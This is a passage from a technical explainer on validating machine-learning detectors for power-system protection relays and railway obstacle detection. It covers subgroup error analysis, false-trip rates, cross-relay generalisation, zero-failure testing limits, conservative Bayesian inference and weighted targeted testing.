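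| | Boosted trees | Convolutional network | Logistic regression | Unbalance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.99999 | 0.99970 | 0.99931 | 0.96966 |
| Missed-trip rate, developed fault | 0.007% | 0.008% | 1.99% | 38.29% |
| Missed-trip rate, fault onset | 2.11% | 10.83% | 29.32% | 99.97% |
| False-trip rate, deep pre-fault | 0.006% | 0.023% | 0.002% | 0% |
| False-trip rate, near pre-fault | 0.011% | 0.025% | 0.004% | 0% |
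| False-trip rate, post-clearing | 0.138% | 0.122% | 0.164% | 0.161% |
| Episodes with a false trip after clearing | 11.3% | 12.7% | 16.8% | 19.1% |
| Median delay | 1.31 ms | 1.49 ms | 1.84 ms | 10.19 ms |
| 95th-percentile delay | 2.43 ms | 3.00 ms | 14.03 ms | 20.68 ms |

During developed faults, logistic regression missed about 280 times as many windows as the boosted trees, although their AUCs differ by only 0.0007. This can happen because AUC covers every false-trip rate from 0 to 1, while the budget permits only rates up to 0.001, which contribute at most 0.001 to the area. A detector that missed every fault at the permitted rates and caught every fault at higher rates would be useless as a relay but would still have an AUC of 0.999.

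Misses at fault onset are less serious than they appear from the miss rates, because a detector that misses the first window can still trip at the next decision. The first window may contain less than 2.5 milliseconds of the fault. The convolutional network missed about one onset window in nine, but 95 per cent of its trips came within 3 milliseconds. Whether the lost time matters depends on how fast the protection scheme has to act. The delays in the table exclude the time needed for filtering, communication, computing and opening the breaker.

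They also exclude faults that never produced a trip. Within 40 milliseconds, the boosted trees and the convolutional network had tripped for every fault long enough to be counted, while logistic regression had failed to trip for 0.23 per cent and the unbalance rule for 25.5 per cent. Logistic regression's trip signal also dropped out during the fault in 11.1 per cent of the episodes in which it had tripped, against 0.31 per cent for the boosted trees. Its longest run of misses averaged 475 milliseconds across the test runs, compared with 7.8 milliseconds for the boosted trees. A relay that needs a sustained signal before it opens the breaker could miss such a fault, and this would not show in the median delay or the AUC.

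The unbalance rule performed badly, but it is not a complete conventional relay with coordinated settings, so the comparison does not show that learned detectors are better than the relays now in service.

### False trips per window and per event

False trips were concentrated after the fault had cleared, probably because currents and voltages take time to settle. For the boosted trees, the false-trip rate after clearing was more than 20 times the rate well before the fault. A false trip then could disconnect a healthy line while the network is recovering.

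About 0.14 per cent of the boosted trees' post-clearing decisions were false trips, but 11.3 per cent of episodes contained at least one. The episode rate is more useful because an operator experiences events, and the rate per window makes the problem look small. The episode rate can't be calculated from the window rate by assuming that errors are independent. The validation set sizes imply about 295 fault-free windows per episode. At the boosted trees' overall false-trip rate of 0.079 per cent, this gives 0.23 false trips per episode. If they occurred at random, about 21 per cent of episodes would contain at least one. The actual share is roughly half that because the false trips come in clusters of about two.

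A stricter budget reduces these false trips but increases misses. In each cell below, the first figure is the missed-trip rate during developed faults, and the second is the share of episodes with a false trip after clearing.

| False-trip budget | Boosted trees | Convolutional network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.007% / 11.3% | 0.008% / 12.7% | 1.99% / 16.8% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.195% / 1.6% | 0.039% / 2.1% | 16.13% / 2.2% |
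| 10⁻⁵ | 1.575% / 0.2% | 3.128% / 0.3% | 45.87% / 0.3% |

The budget also affects which detector looks best. At 10⁻⁴, the convolutional network misses a fifth as many windows as the boosted trees, but at 10⁻⁵ it misses twice as many. Engineers therefore have to derive the budget from the hazard analysis before they compare models. The strictest row is the least certain, because its thresholds allowed only zero to three false trips in a whole validation set. Requiring several consecutive decisions to agree might remove some of the false trips, but it would lengthen the trip delay.

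The low false-trip rates measured before a fault are weak evidence about ordinary operation. The 9,022 episodes total only two and a half hours, whereas a relay that outputs a decision every 2.5 milliseconds makes 1.44 million decisions an hour for years. PROTECT-90 also contains no independent non-fault disturbances, such as the surge of current when a transformer is switched on, and these can resemble faults. Oelhaf and colleagues note that their 304 quantities include sudden changes and high-frequency energy, so models that use them need separate tests on switching events.

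### Fault resistance and fault type

Fault resistance is the resistance of the unintended path that the current takes, for example through a branch. Higher resistance limits the current and makes the fault look more like normal load. All three learned detectors had their highest missed-trip rate in the quarter of faults with the highest resistance.

Fault current was a less reliable guide to where the errors occurred. Logistic regression missed 4.71 per cent of windows in the 20 per cent of faults with the weakest measured current, against 1.08 per cent in the 20 per cent with the strongest. The boosted trees showed no such trend. The relationship had looked smoother when the current was estimated with an approximate formula, but those estimates agreed only moderately with the currents in the waveforms (rank correlation 0.62). Grouping faults by an estimate can therefore be misleading, and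 the measured quantity is a better basis when it is available.

In *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026) simulated faults with resistances only between 0 and 10 ohms. They trained models on the lower 80 per cent of this range and tested them on the rest. A neural network that identifies the type of fault scored nearly as well as before, but the average error of boosted trees that estimate the fault's location rose from 14.8 to 16.8 per cent of the line's length. The tests did not include a broken conductor on dry ground, where the resistance can be far above 10 ohms.

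Logistic regression missed 4.83 per cent of windows during faults from one conductor to ground, 2.41 per cent during faults between two conductors, 0.18 per cent during faults between two conductors and ground, and 0.52 per cent during three-phase faults, which involve all three conductors. Its average of 1.99 per cent depends on the mix of faults, and PROTECT-90 contains these four types in nearly equal numbers, unlike real networks. *Impact of Data Sparsity on Machine Learning for Fault Detection* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2025) cites a share of 5 per cent for three-phase faults. If 80 per cent of the faults on a line were from one conductor to ground, 10 per cent were between two conductors, and the other two types made up 5 per cent each, the same detector would miss about 4.1 per cent of fault windows, about twice the published average.

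### A detector moved to another relay

A utility might want to train one model and install it at many substations. In *Characterizing Cross-Relay Generalization Failure in Machine Learning-Based Power System Protection*, Nadayil Kizhakkethil, Oelhaf and colleagues (2026) simulated a 110 kV grid with three substations in a row and eight line relays. They trained a separate neural network on the voltages and currents at each relay, then tested every network at all eight relays. Of the 64 resulting pairs, 8 used the same relay for training and testing, and 56 used different relays. Each network kept the threshold set at its training relay.

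The researchers reported the F1 score, which combines both types of error:

F1 = 2 × faults detected ÷ (2 × faults detected + false positives + false negatives)

The model flagged a larger share of fault-free windows at other relays than at the training relay (false positives rose from 0.088 to 0.341), but it missed a smaller share of fault windows (false negatives fell from 0.399 to 0.318). The average F1 hardly reflected these changes, at 0.730 for the training relay and 0.734 for the others.

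An example shows why the F1 score didn't reveal the change. Of every 1,000 windows in this dataset, about 680 contain a fault and 320 do not.

| Per 1,000 windows | Same relay | Different relay |
|---|---|---|
| Faults detected | 409 | 464 |
| Faults missed | 271 | 216 |
| False alarms | 28 | 109 |
| F1 from these counts | 0.73 | 0.74 |

False alarms nearly quadrupled, but the model also detected 55 more faults, and F1 counts each detected fault twice. The large share of fault windows makes the problem worse because it leaves few windows in which a false alarm can occur. At a real relay, fewer than 10 windows in 1,000 contain a fault, but even at 10 in 1,000, the same error rates would give an F1 of about 0.12 at the training relay and 0.04 elsewhere.

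The location of the two relays explains most of the pattern.

| Training relay and test relay | Pairs | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same relay | 8 | 0.088 | 0.399 |
| Different relays, same substation | 16 | 0.096 | 0.385 |
| One outer substation to the other | 8 | 0.132 | 0.405 |
| Outer substation to middle | 16 | 0.360 | 0.361 |
| Middle substation to outer | 16 | 0.670 | 0.166 |

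Models from the middle substation flagged two thirds of the healthy windows at the outer ones. Nadayil Kizhakkethil and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random starting points for training, and the false-positive rate of the worst pair in each run averaged 0.908. Picking the worst pair afresh in every run exaggerates this figure somewhat. Averaged over the five runs, the rates for the sixteen pairs from the middle substation to an outer one ranged from 0.497 to 0.807. All of these are high, so the problem is clearly systematic.

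The researchers also found that a measure of how differently a model represents data from two relays did not predict the failures. Larger differences in the healthy windows went with slightly fewer false positives, the opposite of what one would expect. A utility would therefore have to test the model at each new location.

The sizes of these effects may not carry over to other detectors. The neural network was a deliberately simple baseline that received raw, unnormalised voltages and currents, and better data preparation might remove part of the problem. The model also had to detect a fault anywhere in the power network from one relay's measurements, which helps explain why it missed 40 per cent of fault windows even at its own relay. A protective relay instead has to decide whether to disconnect its own line.

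### Missing and distorted measurements

Errors can also be grouped by equipment failure. In *Robustness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization*, Oelhaf, Pashaei and colleagues (2025) removed measurements from 9,023 simulated faults on a 90 kV network. One neural network identified the type of fault and another estimated its location.

| Data available | F1 for fault type | Average location error, % of line length |
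|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.990 | 7.8 |
| No currents | 0.990 | 13.4 |
| No voltages | 0.990 | 20.6 |
| One phase missing | 0.85 to 0.87 | about 9.8 |
| Middle substation missing | about 0.99 | 15.9 |
| 400 samples a second instead of 6,400 | 0.985 | 8.2 |
| 100 samples a second | 0.894 | 14.7 |

Fault classification and fault location have different weak points. Losing all voltages barely affected classification but made the location error more than two and a half times as large. Losing one phase harmed classification the most. Short gaps in communication had little effect on either task, and with 40 milliseconds of data missing, the location error rose only to 8.1 per cent.

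In an earlier experiment, Oelhaf and colleagues had found almost no effect from losing a phase. They had simulated only three-phase faults, which look similar in every phase, so the other two phases could replace the missing one. The later experiment exposed the weakness by including faults on one or two phases. A test set that leaves out a type of fault can make a model look robust to a sensor failure when it isn't.

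The 2025 experiment with three-phase faults also shows why the position of a gap matters. A detector with a 50-millisecond window lost only 0.9 per cent of its F1 score when 40 milliseconds of data were missing, but F1 fell to 0.672 when 45 milliseconds were missing. The longer gap removed the newest 5 milliseconds, which the shorter one had left visible. Without current measurements, the F1 score for detecting a fault stayed near 1, but the score for identifying the faulty line fell by 55.6 per cent.

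The model that performed best on clean data did not always perform best on distorted data. As part of their standardised framework, Oelhaf and colleagues trained models on clean data and tested them on distorted data. For fault location, the neural network's average error on clean data was 10.2 per cent of line length, against 14.8 for boosted trees. Clipping the current peaks to imitate an overloaded current sensor raised the neural network's error to 24.4 per cent and the boosted trees' to 20.6. For fault type, heavy noise cut the boosted trees' F1 score from 0.745 to 0.274, while the neural network's stayed above 0.95 under every distortion.

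All these power studies come from one research group at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg and use closely related simulated networks, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The university's project page, *Coordinated power system protection using machine learning (Netzschutz-KI)*, lists a newer collection of simulated data covering four networks between 20 and 345 kV. It also describes work on field recordings from RTE, the French transmission operator. The existing results are strong evidence that averages can hide large differences, but not that a utility would find the same error rates on its own lines.

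### Darkness, distance and unfamiliar obstacles

There are fewer measurements of this kind for railways, but one experiment on a real track shows the same pattern. In *SynRailObs*, Guo and Rambach (2025) trained obstacle detectors on synthetic images and tested them on an 80-metre track in Chengdu equipped to produce artificial rain and smog. The obstacles included people, rocks, parcels and branches.

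The researchers first judged the detectors on whole events. Each event was a 15-second video, and the result was the majority vote of 150 images. The detectors were right about 93 to 97 per cent of events. Average precision on individual images, measured on a scale from 0 to 100, varied much more.

| Condition | Average precision across the models tested |
|---|---|
| Normal | 59 to 64 |
| Rain | 50 to 54 |
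| Fog | 36 to 47 |
| Darkness | 29 to 34 |
| Obstacle at 0 to 15 metres | 69 to 74 |
| Obstacle at 60 to 75 metres | 42 to 48 |
| Parcel, absent from the training data | 63 to 69 |
| Branch, absent from the training data | 44 to 48 |

The score in darkness was about half its normal value. Guo and Rambach attribute the poor results in fog and darkness to a lack of such images in the training data, and consider the results unacceptable for safety-critical use. Branches were the hardest unfamiliar objects to detect, which is a concern because the detector has to find fallen trees.

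The event accuracy is a poor guide to main-line performance. A train at 100 km/h travels more than 400 metres in 15 seconds, so it can't wait for a vote over the whole video. In the test images, an obstacle 70 metres away was already less than 20 pixels across, and many trains need several hundred metres to stop. The average precision scores can't be converted directly into miss rates, because they also reflect false detections.

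Human drivers have similar weak points. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) collects earlier field results in which drivers typically detected a rectangle of 0.4 square metres, with moderate contrast to its background, from more than 750 metres by day but only 60 metres at night. With low contrast, the daytime distance fell to 240 metres. A detector should therefore be compared with drivers separately in each condition, because an average over day and night would depend mainly on how many night tests it included.

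Neither study measured performance on curves, where the track ahead may leave the camera's view. Guo and Rambach did not report results by curvature. Tagiew and Balaji also published 711 new measurements from train simulators, all on straight track. A safety case for a line with curves needs its own tests on curved track.

Unfamiliar objects need a separate group because a single-camera system of this kind cannot detect objects that nobody labelled during training, as the survey *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) points out. It may also mistake a shadow for an obstacle. Public test sets do not yet fill this gap. *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (Bätz, Klasek and colleagues, 2026) offers 2,500 images for object and track detection, and usefully divides the object task into easy, moderate and hard levels according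 to the size of objects and how much of them is hidden. But its seven object classes are trains, signals, signal poles, catenary poles, road vehicles, bicycles and people, so a detector could get a perfect score without being able to detect a fallen tree, a rock or a cow.

### Choosing groups in advance

Engineers should write down the groups before the final test, because if they choose them after seeing the results, they can find a division that makes almost any model look good or bad. The following procedure combines the lessons of these studies.

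1. **Separate the errors by hazard.** Missed obstacles and unnecessary stops need separate results, as do missed trips and false trips. A combined score such as F1 can be added but cannot replace them.

2. **List what could weaken or change the signal.** Engineers can use the physics of the task, the stated operating domain, incident reports and the knowledge of drivers or protection engineers. The table below gives examples.

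| Division | Power protection | Obstacle detection |
|---|---|---|
| Phase of the event | Before, at onset, during and after the fault | Obstacle first visible, approaching, partly hidden |
| Location | Relay, line, distance along the line | Curve, cutting, tunnel mouth, level crossing |
| Physical condition | Fault type, resistance, source strength | Light, weather, size, contrast |
| State of equipment | Missing phase, overloaded sensor, lost link | Dirty lens, misaligned camera |

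3. **Include the combinations most likely to cause trouble.** Nobody can test every combination, but a small, dark object on a curve at night is an obvious candidate.

4. **Set the boundaries and an error limit for each group.** For the freight train described earlier, the budget was 1.2 misses in a million demands. A group with 1 per cent of the demands would use up that entire budget if the detector missed 1.2 in 10,000 of them.

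5. **Keep related data together.** Windows from one fault overlap and are nearly identical. If some are in the training data and others in the test data, the model is partly tested on examples it has already seen. Engineers should assign whole faults, journeys or locations to one side or the other. Bätz and colleagues divided their railway images by geography for the same purpose.

6. **Report every group.** Each result needs the number of independent events, the range of uncertainty and the group's expected share of demands. The worst group then appears beside both the simple mean and the mean weighted by demand.

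A weighted mean is not enough on its own, even if it reflects real conditions exactly. It could meet the budget even if one level crossing were a hundred times as dangerous as the rest, because few of the railway's demands arise there. People who use that crossing would have little reason to accept the average.

Researchers who follow the standardised framework for power protection would record much of the information needed for this procedure. Oelhaf and colleagues divide a study into seven steps: the protection objective, the physical system, the available measurements, the timing of decisions, the targets and valid samples, the training and validation method, and the results to report. For each step, they list the minimum information a reader needs. For example, "fault analysis" is too vague as a protection objective, because detecting a fault and locating it are different tasks.

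Their test data show why this information matters. In recognising the type of fault at its onset, a program that always answered "no onset" would have scored 89.7 per cent for accuracy but only about 0.09 for macro-averaged F1, which gives every class equal weight. Dividing the results by position along the line also showed that the neural network located faults best near the middle and worst near the ends.

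The framework is a checklist for research and does not certify a relay. Engineers still have to decide whether the groups represent the network where the relay will operate.

### Searching for groups nobody foresaw

A list made in advance can only include conditions that someone thought of. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called REAL that searches for conditions missing from the list. Engineers write a grammar, a set of rules that defines which actors, environments and behaviours can form a scenario. A program generates scenarios from the grammar, runs them in a simulator, and gradually changes them to find more failures. The engineers then group similar failures and look for a common cause.

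Engineers also have to separate failures inside the operating domain from those outside it. If a detector fails in fog so thick that the system should not be running, the remedy may be a clearer limit on its use. If it fails in ordinary fog, the engineers have to change the model, the data or the system around it. After each change, they repeat the search for failures.

Bennaceur and colleagues applied the method to a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians. The failures included scenarios with children, people crossing from left to right, and bad weather. An engineer might well have listed children and bad weather, but the direction of crossing is easier to overlook. For a train, the grammar could combine obstacles, lighting, track curvature and dirt on the lens.

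The search can vary only what the grammar describes and the simulator can reproduce, and Bennaceur and colleagues do not claim that it finds every failure. How often failures occur in the search does not show how often they occur in service, because the program looks for difficult cases. Engineers therefore also need recordings from the real line. They can collect the model's errors and near-errors, sort them by every recorded property, and look for properties that occur more often among the errors than in the rest of the data.

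### Small groups and many comparisons

Dividing the data into smaller groups gives chance more influence on each group's result. Suppose a detector has a 2 per cent chance of missing any obstacle, and engineers test it on 16 groups of 50 independent encounters. On average, each group has one miss. But there is a 73 per cent chance that at least one group has three or more, a miss rate of at least 6 per cent. The worst group would then appear to have at least three times the true miss rate, even though the detector is equally reliable in every group.

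The map of results in the PROTECT-90 study has the same problem. Oelhaf and colleagues divided faults into 16 cells by resistance and by the strength of the power source relative to the line, and marked the cell with the highest error rate. They warn that the mark is "not evidence of a worst subgroup". The number of windows can make the results look more certain than they are. Each detector made 10.4 million test decisions, but these came from only 9,022 faults, each tested three times, and neighbouring windows share most of their data. Uncertainty ranges should therefore be based on faults or encounters rather than windows.

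One remedy is to use a stricter statistical test for each group as the number of groups grows. With 16 groups, engineers who accept a 5 per cent risk of any false alarm can allow about 0.3 per cent for each. But a stricter test also misses more real differences, which is a serious problem in safety work. It is better to find suspicious groups in one set of data and check them in a new set. Engineers can concentrate the new data on those groups, for example by staging more obstacles on dark curves. If a location or other category has only a few independent examples, engineers can train the model on all but one of them, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each. Oelhaf and colleagues recommend this method for small datasets in their framework.

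Small groups can also look safer than they are. A detector that finds all 50 obstacles in a group could still have a true miss rate of nearly 6 per cent. Merging the group with a larger one would hide this uncertainty without reducing it, unless engineers have a physical reason to expect the same performance in both. If they can't collect enough data for a group, they should treat its safety as unproven and either exclude those conditions from the operating domain or protect against them by other means.

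## Show that dangerous failures are rare enough

As noted earlier, a system that detects all 50 obstacles in a test could still have a miss rate of nearly 6 per cent. That limit comes from a general rule for tests without failures, and the same rule gives how much testing a whole safety case would require.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a detector misses each obstacle with probability p, and the encounters are independent of one another. The chance that it gets through n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, engineers choose n so that a detector with a miss probability of p or worse has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing:

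(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which for small p means n ≥ 3/p

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded from 2.996. With 50 encounters, the rule gives 3/50, or 6 per cent. If a hazard arises at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−rt), and the same reasoning gives t ≥ 3/r.

The freight train described earlier has a THR of 10⁻⁷ per hour. To show that it meets this rate, it would have to run for 3 × 10⁷ hours, or some 3,400 years, without a hazard. Testing its error budget of 1.2 misses in a million demands would take equally long, because that requires about 2.5 million independent demands at two a day.

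| Claimed rate per hour | Failure-free hours | One train | 1,000 trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ | 340 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ | 34,000 years | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁹ | 340,000 years | 340 years |

The 95 per cent figure describes the test. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that if the true rate were above the limit, a test this long would have at most a 5 per cent chance of showing no failures. The figure does not mean that there is a 95 per cent probability that the system is safe enough.

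A detector that only just meets the permitted miss probability, p, will probably fail the test. One with half that miss probability has a 22 per cent chance of getting through 2.5 million encounters without a miss. For a 90 per cent chance, its miss probability would need to be about 28 times lower than p. Engineers can plan for a few misses instead, but the test then grows from 3/p encounters to 4.7/p if they allow one miss and 6.3/p if they allow two. They also have to keep the model unchanged throughout the test, because retraining it after a miss produces a new model, for which the earlier encounters no longer count in full.

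### Why testing alone runs out

Two papers from 1993 are the usual references for these limits. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. One copy on test would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

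They also examined whether developers could save time by repairing faults and extrapolating the improvement, a technique called reliability growth modelling. In one of six experimental programs, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six successive versions. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take 340,000 years. Across all six programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

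Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of the unknown failure rate. An observer who starts with no opinion about that rate and watches a system run for t hours without failure should give it a probability of t/(t + s) of surviving another s hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of surviving another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of surviving another million is about one in a thousand.

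A good development process does not close the gap either. If a method has succeeded in all n earlier projects, the same kind of observer should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that leaves an 8 per cent chance that the next system falls short. This estimate assumes that the projects are alike and that somebody has confirmed the earlier successes, which would take many years of service for very low failure rates.

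Later writers often said that the 1993 paper set a hard limit, such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. Littlewood and Strigini, who wrote it, rejected this reading in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), saying that the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the general state of knowledge. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software, but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

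### Faster tests and larger fleets

Butler and Finelli found that testing can be practical for systems that rarely have to act. If each test takes a tenth of a second, their example requires 1.1 million years of testing for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but 1.3 years for one that receives one input a day. They doubted that many real-time systems could benefit, because slower systems usually need longer tests and somebody has to check whether each answer is right.

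Obstacle detection has the right pattern of demands, but staging the tests is slow. Staging 2.5 million encounters on a test track, at ten minutes each, would take 48 years of continuous work. A computer could process that many recorded encounters in three days, at a tenth of a second each, if the recordings existed.

It is much easier to show that missed trips in power protection are rare enough. As calculated earlier, a relay on a 100 km line could miss about one fault in 370 and still meet a THR of 10⁻⁷ per hour, so about 1,100 independent faults without a missed trip would support the claim. The Chinese network mentioned earlier has more faults than that every year, and a simulator can produce them quickly.

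Accelerated testing doesn't help with false trips, because they can happen at any moment. A fleet is more useful here. If the limit for false trips were also 10⁻⁷ per hour, a utility could run the model beside 10,000 existing relays, without connecting it to the breakers, and collect the 3 × 10⁷ hours in four months. But a storm or a switching operation can disturb many relays at once, so these hours would provide less evidence than the same number of independent hours.

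A railway could do something similar by putting disconnected detectors on 1,000 trains that still have drivers. At two demands a day per train, it would collect 2.5 million demands in 3.4 years. Keeping the detectors disconnected also makes their decisions easier to judge. Once an automatic system has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Engineers then have to reconstruct it from the data recorded before the intervention (Salako and Muhammad, 2026, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*).

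The main weakness of fleet evidence is repetition, since a thousand trains passing the same parked car provide little more evidence than one. An obstacle that neither the detector nor the driver notices may also leave no record unless the train hits it.

Experience from one operating domain only partly carries over to another. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much winter driving counts as safety evidence for an autonomous car that will next operate in the same city in summer. In their example, an assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, partly because difficult scenarios make up 9 per cent of driving in summer and 14 per cent in winter. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. An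 assessor would have no comparable reason to assume that the new conditions are no worse if the car went from summer to winter, or if a train moved from an open plain to a line with cuttings and level crossings.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The same amount of testing can support a stronger claim if the assessor already has good reasons to trust the system. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a prior, which assigns probabilities to all possible failure rates before the test. When a test produces few failures or none, the result depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, which nobody can justify in detail. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial statement of prior beliefs that the assessor can defend, and finds the least favourable prior that fits it.

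Zhao and colleagues derived the version below for driverless cars. Here it is applied to the freight train's detector, with a budget of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ misses per demand.

1. **State the prior evidence.** The developers aimed for 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ misses per demand, ten times better than the budget. From the design and earlier checks, the assessor is 90 per cent confident that they succeeded.

2. **Choose the least favourable prior.** The assessor assumes that a detector which meets the goal only just meets it, because a better one would be even more likely to pass. A detector that falls short of the goal is assumed to be just over the budget, because a much worse one would be easier to expose.

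3. **Run the test.** Suppose the detector faces 692,000 independent demands without a miss. A detector exactly at the goal has a 92 per cent chance of doing this, and one just over the budget has a 44 per cent chance.

4. **Update the confidence.** Imagine 1,000 detectors with the same prior evidence. Of the 900 that meet the goal, 828 pass the test. Of the 100 that are over the budget, 44 pass. The assessor can therefore be 95 per cent confident in a detector that passed, because 828 of the 872 survivors are good.

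With θ for the prior confidence, ε for the goal, p for the budget and n for the number of demands without a miss, the formula is:

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Demands without a miss for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 95% | none |
| 90% | 0.69 million |
| 50% | 2.7 million |
| 10% | 4.8 million |

The zero-failure rule requires 2.5 million, so the method can require either less testing or more than the rule does. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern when they calculated how far cars would have to drive to match the fatality rate of human drivers. The classical method required 275 million miles without a fatality. With a goal a hundred times stricter than human performance, conservative inference required 69 million miles for a prior confidence of 90 per cent and 476 million for 10 per cent.

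An assessor who starts with 95 per cent confidence, as in the first row of the table, needs no test at all. This is the method's weak point, because a dispute about the safety case becomes a dispute about the prior. Zhao and colleagues suggest that simple safety equipment around the model could justify a strong prior, because engineers can verify such equipment by conventional methods. They consider it an unsolved problem to justify a prior strong enough for driverless cars. Their method also cannot support any claim stricter than the developers' goal, however long the test.

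If the assessor starts with 90 per cent confidence and assumes that no detector can have a miss probability below 10⁻⁹, a single miss raises the number of demands required from 0.69 million to about 6.5 million. The increase is this large because the miss changes the least favourable prior. The assessor now has to consider that all good detectors might be nearly perfect. A nearly perfect detector would hardly ever miss, so under that prior the miss is strong evidence that the detector is bad.

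Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that a "conservative" result is cautious only for a particular claim, body of evidence and statistical model. The calculation above assumes independent demands, and small departures from independence can change the answer considerably. When Salako and Muhammad allowed for doubt about independence in their 2026 paper, they found that confidence first rose with the number of failure-free tests and then fell towards zero. Long runs of success can come from easy conditions that persist, such as a dry summer in which a detector works perfectly, and a sceptic has to take that explanation more seriously as the run gets longer.

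The same paper shows why records have to distinguish between types of failure. Its example is a safety monitor in a car, which can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. If the monitor fails once after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions, an assessor who knows the type of failure needs about 10¹³ more correct decisions to regain the earlier confidence. An assessor whose records don't show the type would calculate that about a thousandth of that number is enough, and so would accept the monitor sooner.

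### A condition that random tests miss

Suppose the detector always misses the obstacle under a condition, such as low sun behind a wet overhead wire, that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 demands. If engineers test the detector on 10,000 randomly chosen demands, there is a 37 per cent chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) that none of them includes the condition and the test does not reveal the failure.

The condition alone gives the detector a miss probability of 10⁻⁴, about 83 times the error budget. One train would encounter the condition once every 14 years on average, so an operator with a single train might never discover it. In a fleet of 1,000 trains, it would cause a miss about every five days.

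A test of 10,000 demands without a failure is not enough. By the zero-failure rule, it supports a miss probability of 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is 250 times the budget. People may be tempted to treat the remaining gap as a formality because 10,000 successes look impressive. Random testing would need about 30,000 demands to have a 95 per cent chance of revealing the low-sun condition. An engineer who thought of low sun in advance could reveal it by staging a single encounter.

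### Testing hard cases and weighting the results

Targeted sampling puts more tests where engineers expect trouble, so the raw miss rate exaggerates the risk. To correct for this, engineers weight each result by the condition's share of real demands divided by its share of the tests. If rainy nights on curves account for 1 per cent of demands but 5,000 of 10,000 test encounters, each result from those conditions gets a weight of 0.02.

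| Condition | Share of real demands | Encounters | Misses | Weight of each result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy night on a curve | 1% | 5,000 | 20 | 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02 |
| Everything else | 99% | 5,000 | 0 | 0.99 ÷ 0.5 = 1.98 |

The raw miss rate is 0.2 per cent. The weighted estimate is 20 × 0.02 ÷ 10,000, or 4 × 10⁻⁵ per demand, which is 33 times the budget. Random sampling would probably have missed the problem. Only about 100 of 10,000 random encounters would have been on curves on rainy nights, and the detector would have had a 67 per cent chance of handling them all.

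Targeting also makes it practical to set a strict limit for a known weak spot. If the engineers reserve half the error budget for rainy nights on curves, the detector is allowed to miss 6 in 100,000 obstacles there. Showing that it meets this limit takes 50,000 encounters without a miss. A train would need to go through 5 million demands to meet that many by chance.

It does not reduce the amount of testing needed for ordinary conditions. The 5,000 encounters without a miss in those conditions are compatible with a miss probability of 6 × 10⁻⁴, about 500 times the budget. Even if the detector had missed nothing in either group, 10,000 random encounters without a miss would have given an upper limit half as high for the railway as a whole. Engineers can test ordinary conditions lightly only if they have a separate reason to believe that misses there are very rare, and an assessor has to judge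 that reason as part of the prior evidence.

The weighting can go wrong in several ways:

- **The shares are wrong.** If rainy nights on curves make up 3 per cent of demands, the estimate triples. Incident reports may understate the share of conditions in which people overlook obstacles.
- **The staged encounters are too easy.** A clean dummy standing upright between the rails may be easier to detect than a person lying across them in dark clothing.
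- **A real condition has no chance of appearing in the tests.** If nobody included low sun, it contributes nothing to the estimate, and no amount of weighting can restore it.
- **A few results dominate.** One miss in ordinary conditions would have added 2 × 10⁻⁴ to the estimate, as much as 99 misses on rainy nights. A low figure may simply mean that this miss has not happened yet.

Computer searches for rare failures often use importance sampling, a refined form of this method in which an algorithm shifts the tests towards dangerous scenarios. Salako and Muhammad note that such approaches usually need detailed data, a complete prior or a validated simulator. Zhao and colleagues assumed that road tests are statistically representative of real use, and left tests that concentrate on difficult conditions to future work.

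### When simulated evidence counts

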